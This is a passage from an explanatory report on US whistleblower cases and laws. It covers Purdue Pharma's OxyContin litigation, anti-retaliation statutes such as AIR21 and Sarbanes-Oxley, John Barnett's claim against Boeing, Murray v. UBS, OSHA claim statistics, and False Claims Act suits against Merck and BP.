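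That lawyer, Robert McKee, asked the jury for $138,000 in lost wages and $690,000 for emotional pain. He said the case had cost White less than $50,000. At $50,000, the suit was worth bringing if she had at least a 6 percent chance of winning the full $828,000, or a 36 percent chance of winning only the lost wages. McKee guessed that Purdue had spent half a million dollars, and Purdue declined to give a figure. If he was right, Purdue spent the equivalent of about four and a half hours of OxyContin sales, which were $1 billion a year.

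Purdue had reason to spend that much on one dismissal, because other plaintiffs could have used a finding that its marketing was illegal. The Tampa Tribune's *Despite Loss, OxyContin Foes Cheer Lawsuit* (2005) reports a company lawyer's statement that 265 suits over its marketing had been withdrawn or dismissed without any payment, apart from one settlement in West Virginia that admitted no wrongdoing. He expressed sympathy for families who had lost children to the drug but denied that marketing had caused the abuse. Two parents at the trial, who had each lost an 18-year-old son, considered it a victory just to get the case into open court.

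A Florida appeals court later relied on Scriven's reasoning in White's case when it decided a car dealership worker's case, according to Pendas Law. Other Florida courts disagreed until 28 May 2026, when the state's Supreme Court ruled that a reasonable belief is not enough, as Seyfarth's *Florida Supreme Court Clarifies Standard for Private-Sector Whistleblower Claims* (2026) explains. The employee does not have to show that the employer has already broken the law or that any authority has found a violation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Florida Supreme Court Clarifies Standard for Private Sector Whistleblowers Act Claims* (2026). An employee can therefore object before the harm is done, but must be right about the law.

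### Mark Radcliffe's release

Mark Radcliffe was a district sales manager at Purdue, which told doctors that OxyContin was twice as potent as MS Contin, its older painkiller, and therefore cheaper per dose. Some doctors doubted the claim, but Radcliffe's supervisor assured him it was correct. Radcliffe later alleged that it was false, and that government health programmes were paying for OxyContin when the cheaper MS Contin would have worked. His complaint was about fraud and cost more than safety.

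In January 2005 he emailed a Purdue director and the general counsel under the name "John Femaledeer" and offered to settle a whistleblower suit. He later proposed that Purdue invest $40 million in his start-up, and Purdue refused. He also contacted a federal prosecutor anonymously but did not reveal what he knew.

That June, while making deep cuts to its sales force, Purdue offered Radcliffe a choice between a new position and severance. He chose severance, which included more than $40,000 in salary payments he would not otherwise have received, and signed a release of all claims on 1 August. The next day, the government subpoenaed him to testify before the grand jury. On 27 September he filed a qui tam suit, in which a private person sues for fraud on the government and receives a share of any money recovered.

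This looks like an ordinary layoff, since Purdue was cutting many jobs and had offered him another one. His attempt to trade his claims for a $40 million investment made him a poor witness, but it didn't affect whether the potency claim was true.

Radcliffe argued that the release did not cover his suit. He said that the claim belonged to the government, so he had nothing to give up until he filed it, and that a release needed the Attorney General's consent. The appeals court rejected both arguments in March 2010. The law requires consent to dismiss a suit already filed, but Radcliffe had not filed one when he signed the release. He did have a claim to give up, because he knew of the alleged fraud and the law allowed him to sue over it. Agee noted that Radcliffe's offers to settle suggested he understood this.

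The court then had to decide whether enforcing the release would harm the public. In an earlier case, *Green*, the government had learned of an alleged fraud only because a former employee sued, and the court refused to enforce his release. In another, *Hall*, the government had investigated the allegations before the employee signed, and the court enforced the release. Radcliffe's case fell between the two because prosecutors were already asking Purdue's staff about the potency claim but had not finished investigating it.

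The trial judge held that an unfinished investigation was not enough to make the release enforceable, because Radcliffe could still help uncover the fraud. He dismissed the suit anyway because Radcliffe had not described the fraud in enough detail. The appeals court held that the government's knowledge of the allegations was enough to make the release enforceable. The Justice Department had argued for this rule, saying that a company has less to gain from buying an insider's silence when the government already knows, and that courts should not have to examine whether an investigation is complete.

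The rule prevents a company from using a release to stop a qui tam suit over a fraud the government knows nothing about. But an employee deciding whether to sign can rarely find out what a secret investigation has uncovered, and so cannot know whether the release is enforceable. Radcliffe's release cost him his share of any money recovered, and that share is what makes years of work on such a case worthwhile for most people. He could still testify, and the government or another insider could still sue.

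The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in October 2010 (*United States ex rel. Radcliffe v. Purdue Pharma L.P.*, 2010). His wife, Angela Radcliffe, and Steven May, another former Purdue employee, had filed a second suit. A trial judge threw it out because of the earlier ruling, but the same appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, revived it in 2013. The court later dismissed it under a rule that restricts suits based on allegations already made public (Constantine Cannon, *Fourth Circuit Dismisses Lawsuit Based on Lawyer's Knowledge*). After about ten years of litigation, no court had decided whether Purdue misled doctors about the drug's potency.

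### Purdue's complaints about Barry Meier

In 2001 a Purdue insider met Barry Meier, a *New York Times* reporter, in a diner and gave him a handwritten list, headed "Toppers," of ten top-selling representatives with their territories and recent OxyContin sales. The source said every one of those territories had thriving "pill mills," where doctors prescribed the drug for cash. The leading territory was Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, where the DEA had just shut down a pill mill. Purdue's three top executives told Meier they knew of nothing unusual there, and a spokesman attributed the demand to retirees with arthritis.

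In The Free Press' *How I Exposed the Biggest Pharma*, Meier writes that Purdue sent lawyers and paid representatives to attack him from the beginning, and that his editors ignored them. In late 2003, soon after publishing a book about OxyContin, he wrote an article for the *Times* about pain treatment and addiction. Purdue's executives complained to the paper's new public editor, Daniel Okrent, that Meier was using the paper to sell his book. Okrent took their side in his first column, and Meier says the paper then barred him for a time from writing about Purdue and opioids.

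The complaint had some merit. Okrent argued that the paper should not have let a reporter who had written a book against OxyContin cover the drug, according to Slate's *The Accidental Addict* (2004). Meier points out that the article mentioned Purdue only in its eleventh paragraph and left out his book to avoid a conflict. But readers might have wanted to know about the book. The paper could have disclosed the conflict instead of banning one of the best-informed reporters from the subject. Okrent later said he had often wondered whether he had "made a mistake."

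ProPublica's *Inside Purdue Pharma Media Playbook* reports that in October 2004 the *Times* ran an essay by an author whose employer had an undisclosed financial relationship with Purdue. Meanwhile, Meier says, federal prosecutors were using his reporting as a road map.

### What prosecutors had by 2006

Purdue testified to the Senate in 2002 that there had been "a significant number of reports" of abuse since early 2000, and said it believed that virtually all of them involved drug abusers rather than patients under a doctor's care. Prosecutors later found evidence that the company had known of abuse much earlier. Sales representatives used the words "street value," "crush" or "snort" in 117 internal notes about visits to doctors and others from 1997 to 1999. One representative wrote to executives in 1999, "I feel like we have a credibility problem with our product."

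The 117 notes probably cover a tiny share of the visits Purdue's sales force made in three years, so they are weak evidence of how common the abuse was, but they show that reports of it had reached the company. In late 1999, after a Jacksonville provider was arrested for illegal prescribing, Purdue executive David Haddox suggested a crisis-response plan. Michael Friedman, whom the Advisory Board describes as chief executive at the time, dismissed the idea.

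The prosecutors set out their evidence in a report of about 120 pages and recommended felony charges against three executives. Senior Justice Department officials did not support the recommendation, according to a *New York Times* article of May 2018 reposted by Word & Brown as *Origins of an Epidemic*. In 2007 the executives admitted misdemeanours for which they were held responsible as company officers, without being accused of personal wrongdoing.

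When Purdue pleaded guilty, prosecutors said that doctors, journalists and its own sales staff had warned the company, according to KFF Health News' *Purdue Pharma, Executives Plead Guilty to Misbranding OxyContin, Fined $634.5M*. But the plea left out most of the evidence about what executives knew and when. Purdue accepted responsibility for its employees' actions but objected to linking the plea to abuse of OxyContin, The Washington Times (2007) reported.

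### How long the documents stayed hidden

Meier obtained the prosecutors' report around 2017 and described it in the *Times* the next year. Lawsuits by the states brought out more documents. In a 2008 memo that Massachusetts quoted in its complaint, Richard Sackler, a board member and former president of Purdue, warned his family about people who "shift their loyalties rapidly under stress and temptation," according to Bloomberg's *Sackler Family Memo Shows Purdue Pharma Owners Worried About Exposure*. Massachusetts also made two allegations that remain unproven. It said Purdue had paid Udell $6 million to secure his loyalty and silence. It also said that in 2012 an employee asked the head of sales to warn health insurers about doctors on Purdue's list of suspected illegal prescribers, and that Purdue refused, according to RACmonitor's *Opioid Lawsuit Targets Purdue Family and President as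 Defendants*.

Kentucky's lawyers questioned Sackler under oath on 28 August 2015, and the state settled that year for $24 million, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. The transcript stayed sealed until someone leaked it to ProPublica in 2019. Pacific Standard's *Divulged Private Emails Show Purdue Pharma's Deception About the Strength of OxyContin* reported that Purdue called the leak "a clear violation of the court's order." In December 2019, more than 1,000 pages of the Kentucky court records became public. In a 1997 exchange, Sackler learned that Merck Medco, a large manager of prescription benefits, was warning doctors that patients might abuse OxyContin. He proposed a "convincing presentation" to rebut the warning, according to Axios' *New court documents show former Purdue Pharma chief's role in marketing OxyContin* (2019).

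Exhibits from the federal opioid litigation became public in August 2019. They included a 2001 email in which Sackler wrote that he wanted to "bind" patient advocacy groups more closely to Purdue, according to Mother Jones' *Unsealed Documents Show How Purdue Pharma Created a “Pain Movement”* (2019). Posner's *2006 Dept of Justice memo that recommended CRIMINAL charges against PURDUE PHARMA* (2020) and Legal Reader's *2006 Purdue Memo Shows DOJ Watered Down Charges* (2020) reported that a six-page Justice Department memo from October 2006, made public through the bankruptcy in August 2020, recommended charges including conspiracy, money laundering and fraud.

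Companies do not normally publish their emails, so counting from the date a document was written overstates how long sealing and settlement kept it from the public. A fairer estimate counts from when prosecutors or a state obtained it.

| Evidence | Date of the evidence | Prosecutors or a state had it | Public | Total delay | Delay after officials had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales notes on abuse | 1997–1999 | By 2006 | May 2018 | About 19 to 21 years | About 12 years |
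| Sackler's emails on Merck Medco | 1997 | By 2015 | December 2019 | About 22 years | At least 4 years |
| Sackler's testimony | August 2015 | August 2015 | February 2019 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Six-page prosecution memo | October 2006 | October 2006 | August 2020 | Nearly 14 years | Nearly 14 years |

By this measure, sealing, settlement and official secrecy delayed the evidence by roughly 4 to 14 years. The longest delays involved the Justice Department's files. Prosecutors have good reason to keep such files private, since they may contain accusations against people who never get a trial to answer them. But here the secrecy also hid how strong the evidence against the executives was.

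Newspapers were reporting by 2001 that people were abusing OxyContin, but how early Purdue's executives knew stayed hidden for longer. Meier believes that a trial in 2007 might have changed the course of the epidemic. Nobody can test that, but a trial would probably have made much of the evidence public about a decade sooner. Sackler and other family members involved with Purdue have insisted that they did nothing wrong and knew nothing of the company's crimes.

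The prosecutors' full report remains unpublished, according to Paul Pelletier, a former federal prosecutor interviewed in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Paul Pelletier on Corporate Crime and Corporate Power in America*. Senators Hassan and Whitehouse were pressing for its release in August 2020 (*Senators Hassan, Whitehouse Continue to Press for 2006 Purdue Pharma Prosecution Memo*, Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, 2020). The sentence Purdue received in April 2026 requires it to host a public repository of documents about the criminal charges, according to the Department of Justice. Those charges cover Purdue's conduct from 2007 onwards, so the repository may add little about what executives knew in the 1990s.

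## What laws against retaliation delivered

Karen White's claim against Purdue failed after a judge ruled that Florida's law protected her only if the company had actually broken a law. The main federal laws against retaliation also cover reports of alleged or reasonably suspected violations, so a worker who turns out to be mistaken can still have a claim. But each law covers only certain industries or subjects, and a claim can take many years.

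### How a claim runs

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, investigates claims under 25 federal statutes. One of them is AIR21, the aviation law of 2000. A worker who claims under AIR21 has to prove four things, as the National Law Review sets them out:

1. The worker made a protected report, for example by telling a manager or the FAA about a suspected breach of a safety rule.
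2. The employer knew about the report.
3. The employer then harmed the worker's position. Besides dismissal, OSHA counts demotion, discipline, blacklisting, intimidation and any reassignment that damages the worker's chances of promotion.
4. The report was a "contributing factor" in that harm.

The employer can still win if it shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action if the employee had not made the report. This standard is much higher than the usual one in civil cases, which requires showing only that a claim is more likely true than not.

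Suppose a judge is sure that a safety report played some part in a dismissal, but thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company would have dismissed the worker anyway. Under AIR21 the worker wins, because a 60 percent chance falls short of the clear and convincing evidence the company must provide. Some other laws use a "but for" test, under which the worker must prove that the dismissal would not have happened without the report. This worker would lose under that test, because the chance that the report made the difference is only 40 percent.

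The worker has to file a complaint with OSHA within 90 days of the alleged retaliation. OSHA can investigate only if the complaint itself sets out a basic case and the employer has not already proved its defence. It is supposed to hear from the employer and investigate within 60 days of receiving the complaint, according to the Federal Register (2003).

After OSHA decides, either side can ask for a full hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the Department of Labor and sits without a jury. According to OSHA, the loser can appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board, whose decision the Secretary of Labor may review, and then to a federal court of appeals. A worker who wins can get the job back, with lost pay and compensation for other harm, but AIR21 does not allow punitive damages.

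OSHA can also order an employer to reinstate a worker while the case continues. That could matter more than the final award, because few people can wait years for a salary. But the employer might not comply. According to the Department of Labor, a federal court in Oklahoma refused in 2006 to enforce such an order against American Airlines, after an administrative law judge had dismissed the underlying complaint. Advocates quoted by Whistleblower Network News see a loophole in the law's provisions for enforcing these orders.

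### Three laws compared

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects people who complain about dangers in their own workplace. The comparison below draws on OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024).

| | AIR21 | Sarbanes-Oxley | Section 11(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Airlines, aircraft manufacturers and designers, and their contractors and suppliers | Public companies, their subsidiaries and contractors, and credit rating organisations | Private employers in general, and the Postal Service |
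| Reports protected | Violations of aviation safety rules | Fraud on shareholders, some other frauds, and breaches of securities rules | Workplace safety and health |
| Deadline to file | 90 days | 180 days | 30 days |
| What the worker must prove about the cause | Contributing factor | Contributing factor | But for |
| Can the worker take the case to federal court? | Only on appeal | Yes, if the department has not decided within 180 days | No |
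| Where the worker can challenge a dismissal by OSHA | Administrative law judge | Administrative law judge | OSHA itself |

Of these laws, Section 11(c) covers the most people but gives them the least control over their cases. If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe that an employer retaliated, the Department of Labor's lawyers decide whether to sue. If OSHA dismisses the complaint, the worker can only ask the agency to review its own decision, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. BP's refinery workers at Texas City would mostly have had to rely on this law if managers had punished them for complaining about dangerous equipment.

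BP's pipeline workers in Alaska had a better law, the Pipeline Safety Improvement Act, which gives workers 180 days to file a complaint and uses the contributing-factor test. The Act also covers contractors, which would include Acuren, but Stuart Sneed still lost his legal battle after the firm dismissed him.

### John Barnett's claim against Boeing

John Barnett was a quality manager at Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington. In November 2010 Boeing sent him to its new 787 factory in North Charleston, South Carolina, to help set up quality control. Most of what follows comes from his *First Amended Complaint*, which his lawyers filed with the Department of Labor in May 2021. Its claims about retaliation remain allegations.

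Barnett objected to a programme that let mechanics inspect and approve their own work. He complained that workers were taking parts from one aircraft and installing them in another without recording it. In August 2014 he found that some floor fasteners shed slivers of titanium up to three inches long, which fell onto wiring and electrical boxes. In 2016 he reported that 75 of 300 emergency oxygen bottles had failed in a test. He also objected when another group closed the files on 176 lost defective parts without investigating.

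Some of these reports were at least partly right. The FAA audited ten aircraft and found slivers in all of them. Boeing concluded that the slivers did not threaten safety, but changed its process to keep them out of new aircraft. According to Tully (2024), in *The Boeing whistleblower testified for 12 hours before his suicide*, Boeing also acknowledged that some of the oxygen equipment did not work and said it had fixed the problem. Boeing said it had reviewed all of Barnett's concerns and that its engineers had found no effect on safety.

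Barnett said his managers responded by lowering his performance ratings, removing him from investigations and blocking his transfers to other jobs. In 2015 they moved him from the assembly line to a storage area for faulty parts, which he found humiliating. In January 2017 someone told him his name was on a list of 49 "Quality Managers to get rid of."

His strongest evidence may be what his managers wrote about him. His July 2014 review criticised him for using email "to express process violations" instead of speaking in person. A corrective plan the next month told him to "stop using e-mail to argue or stress a point or quality requirement." An email recording a violation is a report, so a manager who marks someone down for sending one comes close to admitting that the report contributed to the low score.

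Boeing's lawyers offered a different explanation, questioning Barnett about reviews and emails that criticised his interpersonal skills. They also produced one in which a manager thanked him for his work on the slivers. A manager at the factory had written that he was technically one of the best "but lacks people skills." An employer can object to how someone raises problems without objecting to their being raised, though a manager who resents the reports might make the same criticism. A judge would have had to decide which explanation was right in Barnett's case.

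The 90-day deadline was another obstacle. Barnett filed on 16 January 2017, so only acts since about 18 October 2016 could count by themselves. The low rating and the move to the parts store were much older, so his lawyers argued that everything since 2010 formed a single hostile work environment. Under a 2002 Supreme Court decision on employment discrimination, one act within the deadline is enough for earlier acts of the same kind to count. By Barnett's account, Boeing committed an act within the deadline when it refused, after his October 2016 ethics complaint, to let him move to its propulsion division.

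Barnett also had to explain why he had left, because he had retired, on 1 March 2017, and had not been fired. His lawyers argued that this was a constructive discharge, meaning that Boeing had made his working conditions so intolerable that resigning amounted to being dismissed.

| Date | What happened | Time since he filed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2017 | Barnett files his claim with OSHA | – |
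| March 2017 | He retires, and OSHA's 60 days run out | 2 months |
| 2020 | OSHA finds that Boeing did not violate his protections | 3 to 4 years |
| May 2021 | His lawyers file the amended complaint with an administrative law judge | 4 years 3 months |
| 7–8 March 2024 | He testifies for about 12 hours in depositions | 7 years 2 months |
| 9 March 2024 | He dies before a third day of testimony | 7 years 2 months |
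| March 2025 | His family sues Boeing over his death | 8 years 2 months |
| August 2025 | A judge approves a settlement of the retaliation claim | 8 years 7 months |

Boeing asked the administrative law judge to dismiss Barnett's claim. The judge refused, holding that the complaint "adequately alleges a pattern of retaliatory conduct." The ruling meant only that Barnett would have a case if he could prove his allegations.

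John Barnett never had a hearing. In March 2024 he began giving a deposition, which is testimony under oath before a hearing. Boeing's lawyers questioned him on the first day and his own lawyer on the second. He had planned to start driving home to Louisiana that evening but agreed to stay another day, saying, "I've been waiting for seven years." He died by suicide at 62, before the next session.

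His family's lawsuit alleged that Boeing's conduct had caused his post-traumatic stress, depression and panic attacks, and that he would not otherwise have taken his life, Fortune (2025) reported. The two sides settled before Boeing answered the suit in court, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Family of Boeing whistleblower settles lawsuit with aircraft maker over his death*. Boeing agreed to pay at least $50,000 for the death claim, including $20,000 for legal fees and costs, but denied that it had contributed to his death. Claims Journal reported that a wider settlement, which also ended the retaliation claim, is confidential, so the total could be much larger.

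The only official finding on retaliation is OSHA's from 2020, which favoured Boeing. Barnett was still contesting it when he died. No judge decided whether his reports had contributed to his poor ratings, his move or his failed applications, and nobody ruled on whether Boeing had forced him out or was responsible for his death.

Martin Bickeboeller, the Boeing engineer who reported faults in the 787's supply chain, also brought an AIR21 claim. He and Boeing settled it in October 2024, and the judge sealed the sensitive material. At least three other claims against Boeing have ended since 2020, according to the Department of Labor. Judges closed two without a full hearing, and the worker withdrew the third. No judge in these five cases heard the evidence and then ruled on how Boeing treats people who report safety problems.

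### Murray v. UBS and the "contributing factor"

If Barnett had been able to use Sarbanes-Oxley, he could have gone to federal court in the summer of 2017, 180 days after filing his complaint. The case of Trevor Murray, whom the bank UBS dismissed after he reported violations of securities rules, suggests Barnett might still have waited a long time.

Murray sued UBS in 2014 and won a jury verdict in 2017. According to Miller Nash, the jury awarded him $653,300 in lost pay and $250,000 for other harm, and UBS also faced about $1.77 million of his legal costs. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, threw out the verdict because the jury had not been required to find that UBS intended to retaliate.

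On 8 February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, the Court held that a whistleblower must prove that the report contributed to the employer's action, but does not have to prove "retaliatory intent." This matters because an employer's motives are hard to prove. Under the ruling, an engineer who is removed because their reports keep delaying deliveries still has a claim, even if the manager felt no ill will.

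The ruling also affects aviation workers, because the words the Court interpreted come from AIR21, the aviation law on which Sarbanes-Oxley's burden of proof is based.

Murray lost his award again a year later, in February 2025, when the Second Circuit held that the trial judge's instruction to the jury was too loose. The judge had told jurors that a report was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. Judge Michael Park wrote for the Second Circuit that the report "must actually cause or help cause the termination decision" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

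A hypothetical layoff shows the difference. At a meeting to choose who will go, a manager complains about an engineer's safety reports, but the company has already decided to close the engineer's whole department. Jurors given the first definition might find for the engineer, because such complaints tend to influence layoff decisions. Under the second, they should find for the company, because the reports did not help cause this dismissal. Park's reading of "contributing" is reasonable, but it may let an employer win at the first step with an argument it would otherwise have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

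Murray asked the Supreme Court to hear the case again. His *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) argued that eight other federal appeals courts used the broader definition. The Court declined on 24 November 2025, so the strength of a worker's claim may depend on where in the country it is filed. The decision also meant that UBS did not owe Murray the award, more than eleven years after he sued. His lawyer said they were "no less dedicated to obtaining justice" than at the first trial eight years earlier, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (2025).

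### How often claims succeed

OSHA publishes the outcome of every claim it closes, so its figures are a full count of the first stage. The table combines fiscal years 2018 to 2023.

| Outcome at OSHA, 2018–2023 | AIR21 | Sarbanes-Oxley | Section 11(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the worker | 13 (3%) | 9 (1%) | 105 (1%) |
| Settled | 81 (17%) | 156 (19%) | 3,443 (27%) |
| Dismissed | 330 (68%) | 466 (58%) | 6,966 (54%) |
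| Withdrawn | 60 (12%) | 83 (10%) | 2,443 (19%) |
| Moved to federal court | – | 89 (11%) | – |
| Total | 484 | 803 | 12,957 |

In 2023, OSHA found for the worker in 2 of 66 AIR21 claims. It dismissed 43, workers withdrew 12, and 9 settled. Of 114 Sarbanes-Oxley claims, OSHA found for the worker in 2 and dismissed 73. Workers withdrew 10, 17 settled, and 12 moved to court.

Workers covered by Section 11(c), the weakest of the three laws, settled most often. Many of their claims concern everyday matters such as reporting an injury at work, which may be cheaper to settle than a dispute over an aircraft's production records, so the higher settlement rate does not show that the "but for" test helps workers. The comparison suggests that the wording of the burden of proof is only one influence on what workers get.

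The law may fail fewer aviation whistleblowers than the roughly 97 percent these figures suggest, because a win rate leaves out settlements. Employers have most reason to settle when the worker's evidence is strong, so the claims left for OSHA to decide are likely to be weaker than average. Some of those it dismisses will have been filed too late or by workers the statute does not cover.

OSHA's figures don't show how many valid AIR21 claims failed. In the table, of every 100 claims, roughly 3 win, 17 settle and 80 get nothing from OSHA. If only 20 of the 100 were valid, they could be the 20 that won or settled, and no valid claim would have failed. If 60 were valid, at least 40 of them failed. To find out, someone would have to examine a sample of the dismissed claims and judge how many were valid.

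OSHA's decision is also only the first stage. Barnett's claim would appear in the agency's statistics as a dismissal, although Boeing later settled with his estate. The Department of Labor lists 40 AIR21 cases that reached its judges under docket numbers from 2021 and 2022. Of these, 22 ended in a settlement, including one during an appeal, and 14 in a dismissal or a decision for the employer. Judges granted relief to the worker in two. One case was withdrawn, and the list gives no outcome for the remaining one. The list skips some docket numbers, so it may be incomplete, but it suggests that workers who persist often get something.

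The amount a worker receives in a settlement is usually secret. An employer may pay a large sum because it expects to lose, or a small one because a hearing would cost more. A settlement also rarely establishes whether the worker was right. The payment may be a good result for the worker, but colleagues wondering whether it is safe to speak learn only that the dispute took years and that nobody will discuss how it ended.

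Delay probably makes some people give up or settle for less, and OSHA has fewer people to handle the claims. Its full-time whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while new cases rose from 3,243 to 3,352, according to figures from Conn Maciel Carey and OSHA. New cases per employee rose from about 22 to about 29. OSHA's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would move 38 of the 114 employees to a new civil rights office, which would take over every claim outside Section 11(c), including those under AIR21 and Sarbanes-Oxley. The new office would also enforce other civil rights laws.

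### Who the laws leave out

Until 2020, AIR21 covered airlines and their contractors and subcontractors but did not mention aircraft manufacturers. Barnett's filing quotes this older wording, so his claim could succeed only if Boeing counted as an airline contractor. Whether a manufacturer counted as one was open to argument. In one case summarised by the Department of Labor, a worker said his employer had fired him for reporting safety problems on an aircraft that was flight-tested in Wichita, Kansas. OSHA rejected the claim because the employer was not an airline. The worker argued that it was at least an airline's contractor, and the department's chief judge let the case continue.

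In 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress extended the law to explicitly cover aircraft manufacturers, designers and their suppliers. Before that change, Curtis Ewbank had first objected to the MAX's design and Ed Pierson had first objected to its production. If Boeing had fired either man then, he would have had to argue first that the law applied to Boeing.

Drug companies are still mostly outside this system. One of the 25 statutes OSHA enforces protects people who report violations of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on drug safety, but it covers only employees of food companies. A Merck scientist who reported a dangerous drug could use Sarbanes-Oxley only by presenting the matter as fraud, for example against shareholders. Purdue had no public shareholders, so its employees would have struggled to do even that.

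Offshore oil workers have no anti-retaliation statute of their own, although pipeline, nuclear and railway workers do. The Seaman's Protection Act covers only some people who work offshore, namely crew on US-flagged or American-owned vessels. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the House of Representatives passed a bill to protect offshore oil workers who report dangers, but the Senate did not pass it.

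## What rewards, ombudsmen and outside channels delivered

A worker who wins a retaliation claim can get their job back, but the award does not fix the aircraft or pipeline the worker warned about. Other protections are also meant to address the hazard. The US government pays insiders who expose certain frauds, some companies set up hotlines or hire an ombudsman, and some workers go to Congress, a journalist or a union. A protection can change what a company does without helping the worker who spoke up, or the reverse, so the two effects need separate evidence.

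### How a qui tam suit works

The False Claims Act lets private people bring qui tam suits over fraud on the government. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31*, such a suit proceeds like this:

1. The whistleblower files the complaint under seal, so the company does not see it, and gives the government nearly all the evidence in writing.
2. The government has 60 days to investigate. A court can extend this period.
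3. The government takes over the case or declines it. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone.
4. If the government takes over, it runs the case. It can settle or drop the case against the whistleblower's wishes, after a court hearing.
5. If the case brings in money, the whistleblower receives a share.

The whistleblower must have a lawyer, according to the Department of Justice, and nobody else can bring a second suit over the same facts.

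The whistleblower's share of the recovery is 15 to 25 percent if the government takes over the case and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. A company that loses owes three times what the government lost, plus penalties. Suppose a drug maker overcharged the government by $20 million and has to pay $60 million. The whistleblower would receive $9 million to $15 million if the government ran the case, or $15 million to $18 million if the whistleblower won it alone. The share is at most 10 percent if the suit rests mainly on information that was already public. A court can cut the share of someone who planned the fraud, and someone convicted of taking part in it gets nothing. A whistleblower who pursues a clearly frivolous suit alone may have to pay the company's legal costs.

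The Act also forbids retaliation, and it protects workers better than AIR21 does. They have three years to sue instead of 90 days, can go straight to federal court, and can recover double their lost pay.

A reward can offset fear. In the example of the 100 engineers, only 10 still spoke after a colleague's dismissal, because they had to value the repair at more than 36 months' pay. If success also brings a reward A, an engineer speaks when

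p × (V + A) > q × C

With a reward of 24 months' pay, V has to exceed only 36 − 24 = 12 months' pay, so 70 engineers speak again, although retaliation is just as likely as before. But the size of a real reward depends on how much money the government lost, not on how many people were in danger, so an engineer who finds a fault in an airliner built for a private airline usually can't claim a reward.

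### Dean Steinke's suit over Merck's prices

Dean Steinke, a district sales manager in Michigan who had worked at Merck for about 12 years, sued the company in December 2000. His lawyer told ABC7 New York that he sued after Merck had ignored his internal complaints. A month later he left for a small drug company.

The government alleged that Merck had about 15 programmes that paid doctors for "training" or "market research" but were really meant to get them to use its drugs. It also said Merck sold Zocor, a cholesterol drug, and Vioxx to hospitals at deep discounts if they used large quantities instead of competitors' drugs. Drug makers must report their best prices so that Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor, gets the same discounts. Merck left these prices out by classing them as "nominal." It denied any wrongdoing but agreed in February 2008 to pay $399 million plus interest,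 according to the Department of Justice's *Merck to Pay More than $650 Million to Resolve Claims* (2008).

Steinke received $44.7 million from the federal government and $23.5 million from the states, about 17 percent of the settlement. The case took more than seven years. His lawyer said that a whistleblower is in "a very lonely and isolated circumstance" while the government investigates.

Whether the suit changed Merck is less clear. Prosecutors said the company ended the practices and began complying with the pricing rules in 2001, before it knew about the investigation (The Washington Times, 2008). But the same article says that pricing programmes in the case ran until 2006, so the prosecutors may have meant only some of them. Merck also signed a five-year integrity agreement with the health department's inspector general.

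The suit concerned Merck's pricing of Vioxx and its payments to doctors, not heart attacks. Even a complaint about heart attacks would have done little to warn patients while it was sealed.

### The Merck virologists and the mumps vaccine

Stephen Krahling and Joan Wlochowski worked in a Merck laboratory that tested the company's mumps vaccine. Merck wanted to lower the amount of live virus it promised on the label for the end of the vaccine's shelf life. The FDA required evidence that at least 90 percent of people given weaker doses would develop antibodies. When Merck tested blood samples against wild strains of mumps, the results ranged from 76 percent down to 56 percent or lower. Merck then proposed testing against a version of the vaccine's own strain, which the FDA accepted as wild, and added rabbit antibodies to the samples.

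In 2001 one of the two whistleblowers told the FDA that the laboratory was destroying data and fraudulently lowering its count of people with antibodies before vaccination, which would make the vaccine look more effective. The FDA inspected the laboratory and found that staff had changed raw data without justification. Merck retrained the staff and did a reanalysis, which it said produced the same results. The FDA rejected the reanalysis and in 2004 refused the new label. In 2007 it approved a label change based on a different test, which it had come to accept as the science developed.

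Krahling and Wlochowski sued in April 2010. The government declined to join in 2012, a judge ruled for Merck in 2023, and they lost their appeal in August 2024. Neither court decided whether Merck had deceived anyone. In *United States of America ex rel. Krahling v. Merck & Co*, Judge Shwartz (2024) assumed that it had, but held that the deception was not "material," meaning that it could not have affected the government's decision to pay. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which buys vaccines for children whose families may not be able to afford them, signed about 18 annual contracts between 2001 and 2019 and kept buying after it learned of the allegations. It also relied on its own studies, in which two doses were typically 88 percent effective.

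Merck was the only licensed seller in the United States until 2022, so the CDC's purchases are weak evidence that the agency did not care about the test results. It could have cared a great deal and still preferred this vaccine to none. Shwartz answered that the CDC kept buying from Merck after GlaxoSmithKline entered the market, and treated the two vaccines as interchangeable. That is a good reason to think the vaccine worked, but weaker evidence of whether honest test results would have mattered to the CDC 20 years earlier.

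The report to the FDA in 2001 led to an inspection and retraining in Merck's laboratory. The virologists' lawsuit lasted 14 years and brought them no reward.

### Kenneth Abbott and BP's Atlantis platform

Kenneth Abbott worked in the offices of BP's Atlantis oil platform, in the Gulf of Mexico, from August 2008 to February 2009. He came to believe that BP lacked some required engineering documents and that engineers had not approved many of the others. He sued in April 2009 and testified to Congress that June. The Interior Department began to review the platform as a result of his suit and later opened a full investigation.

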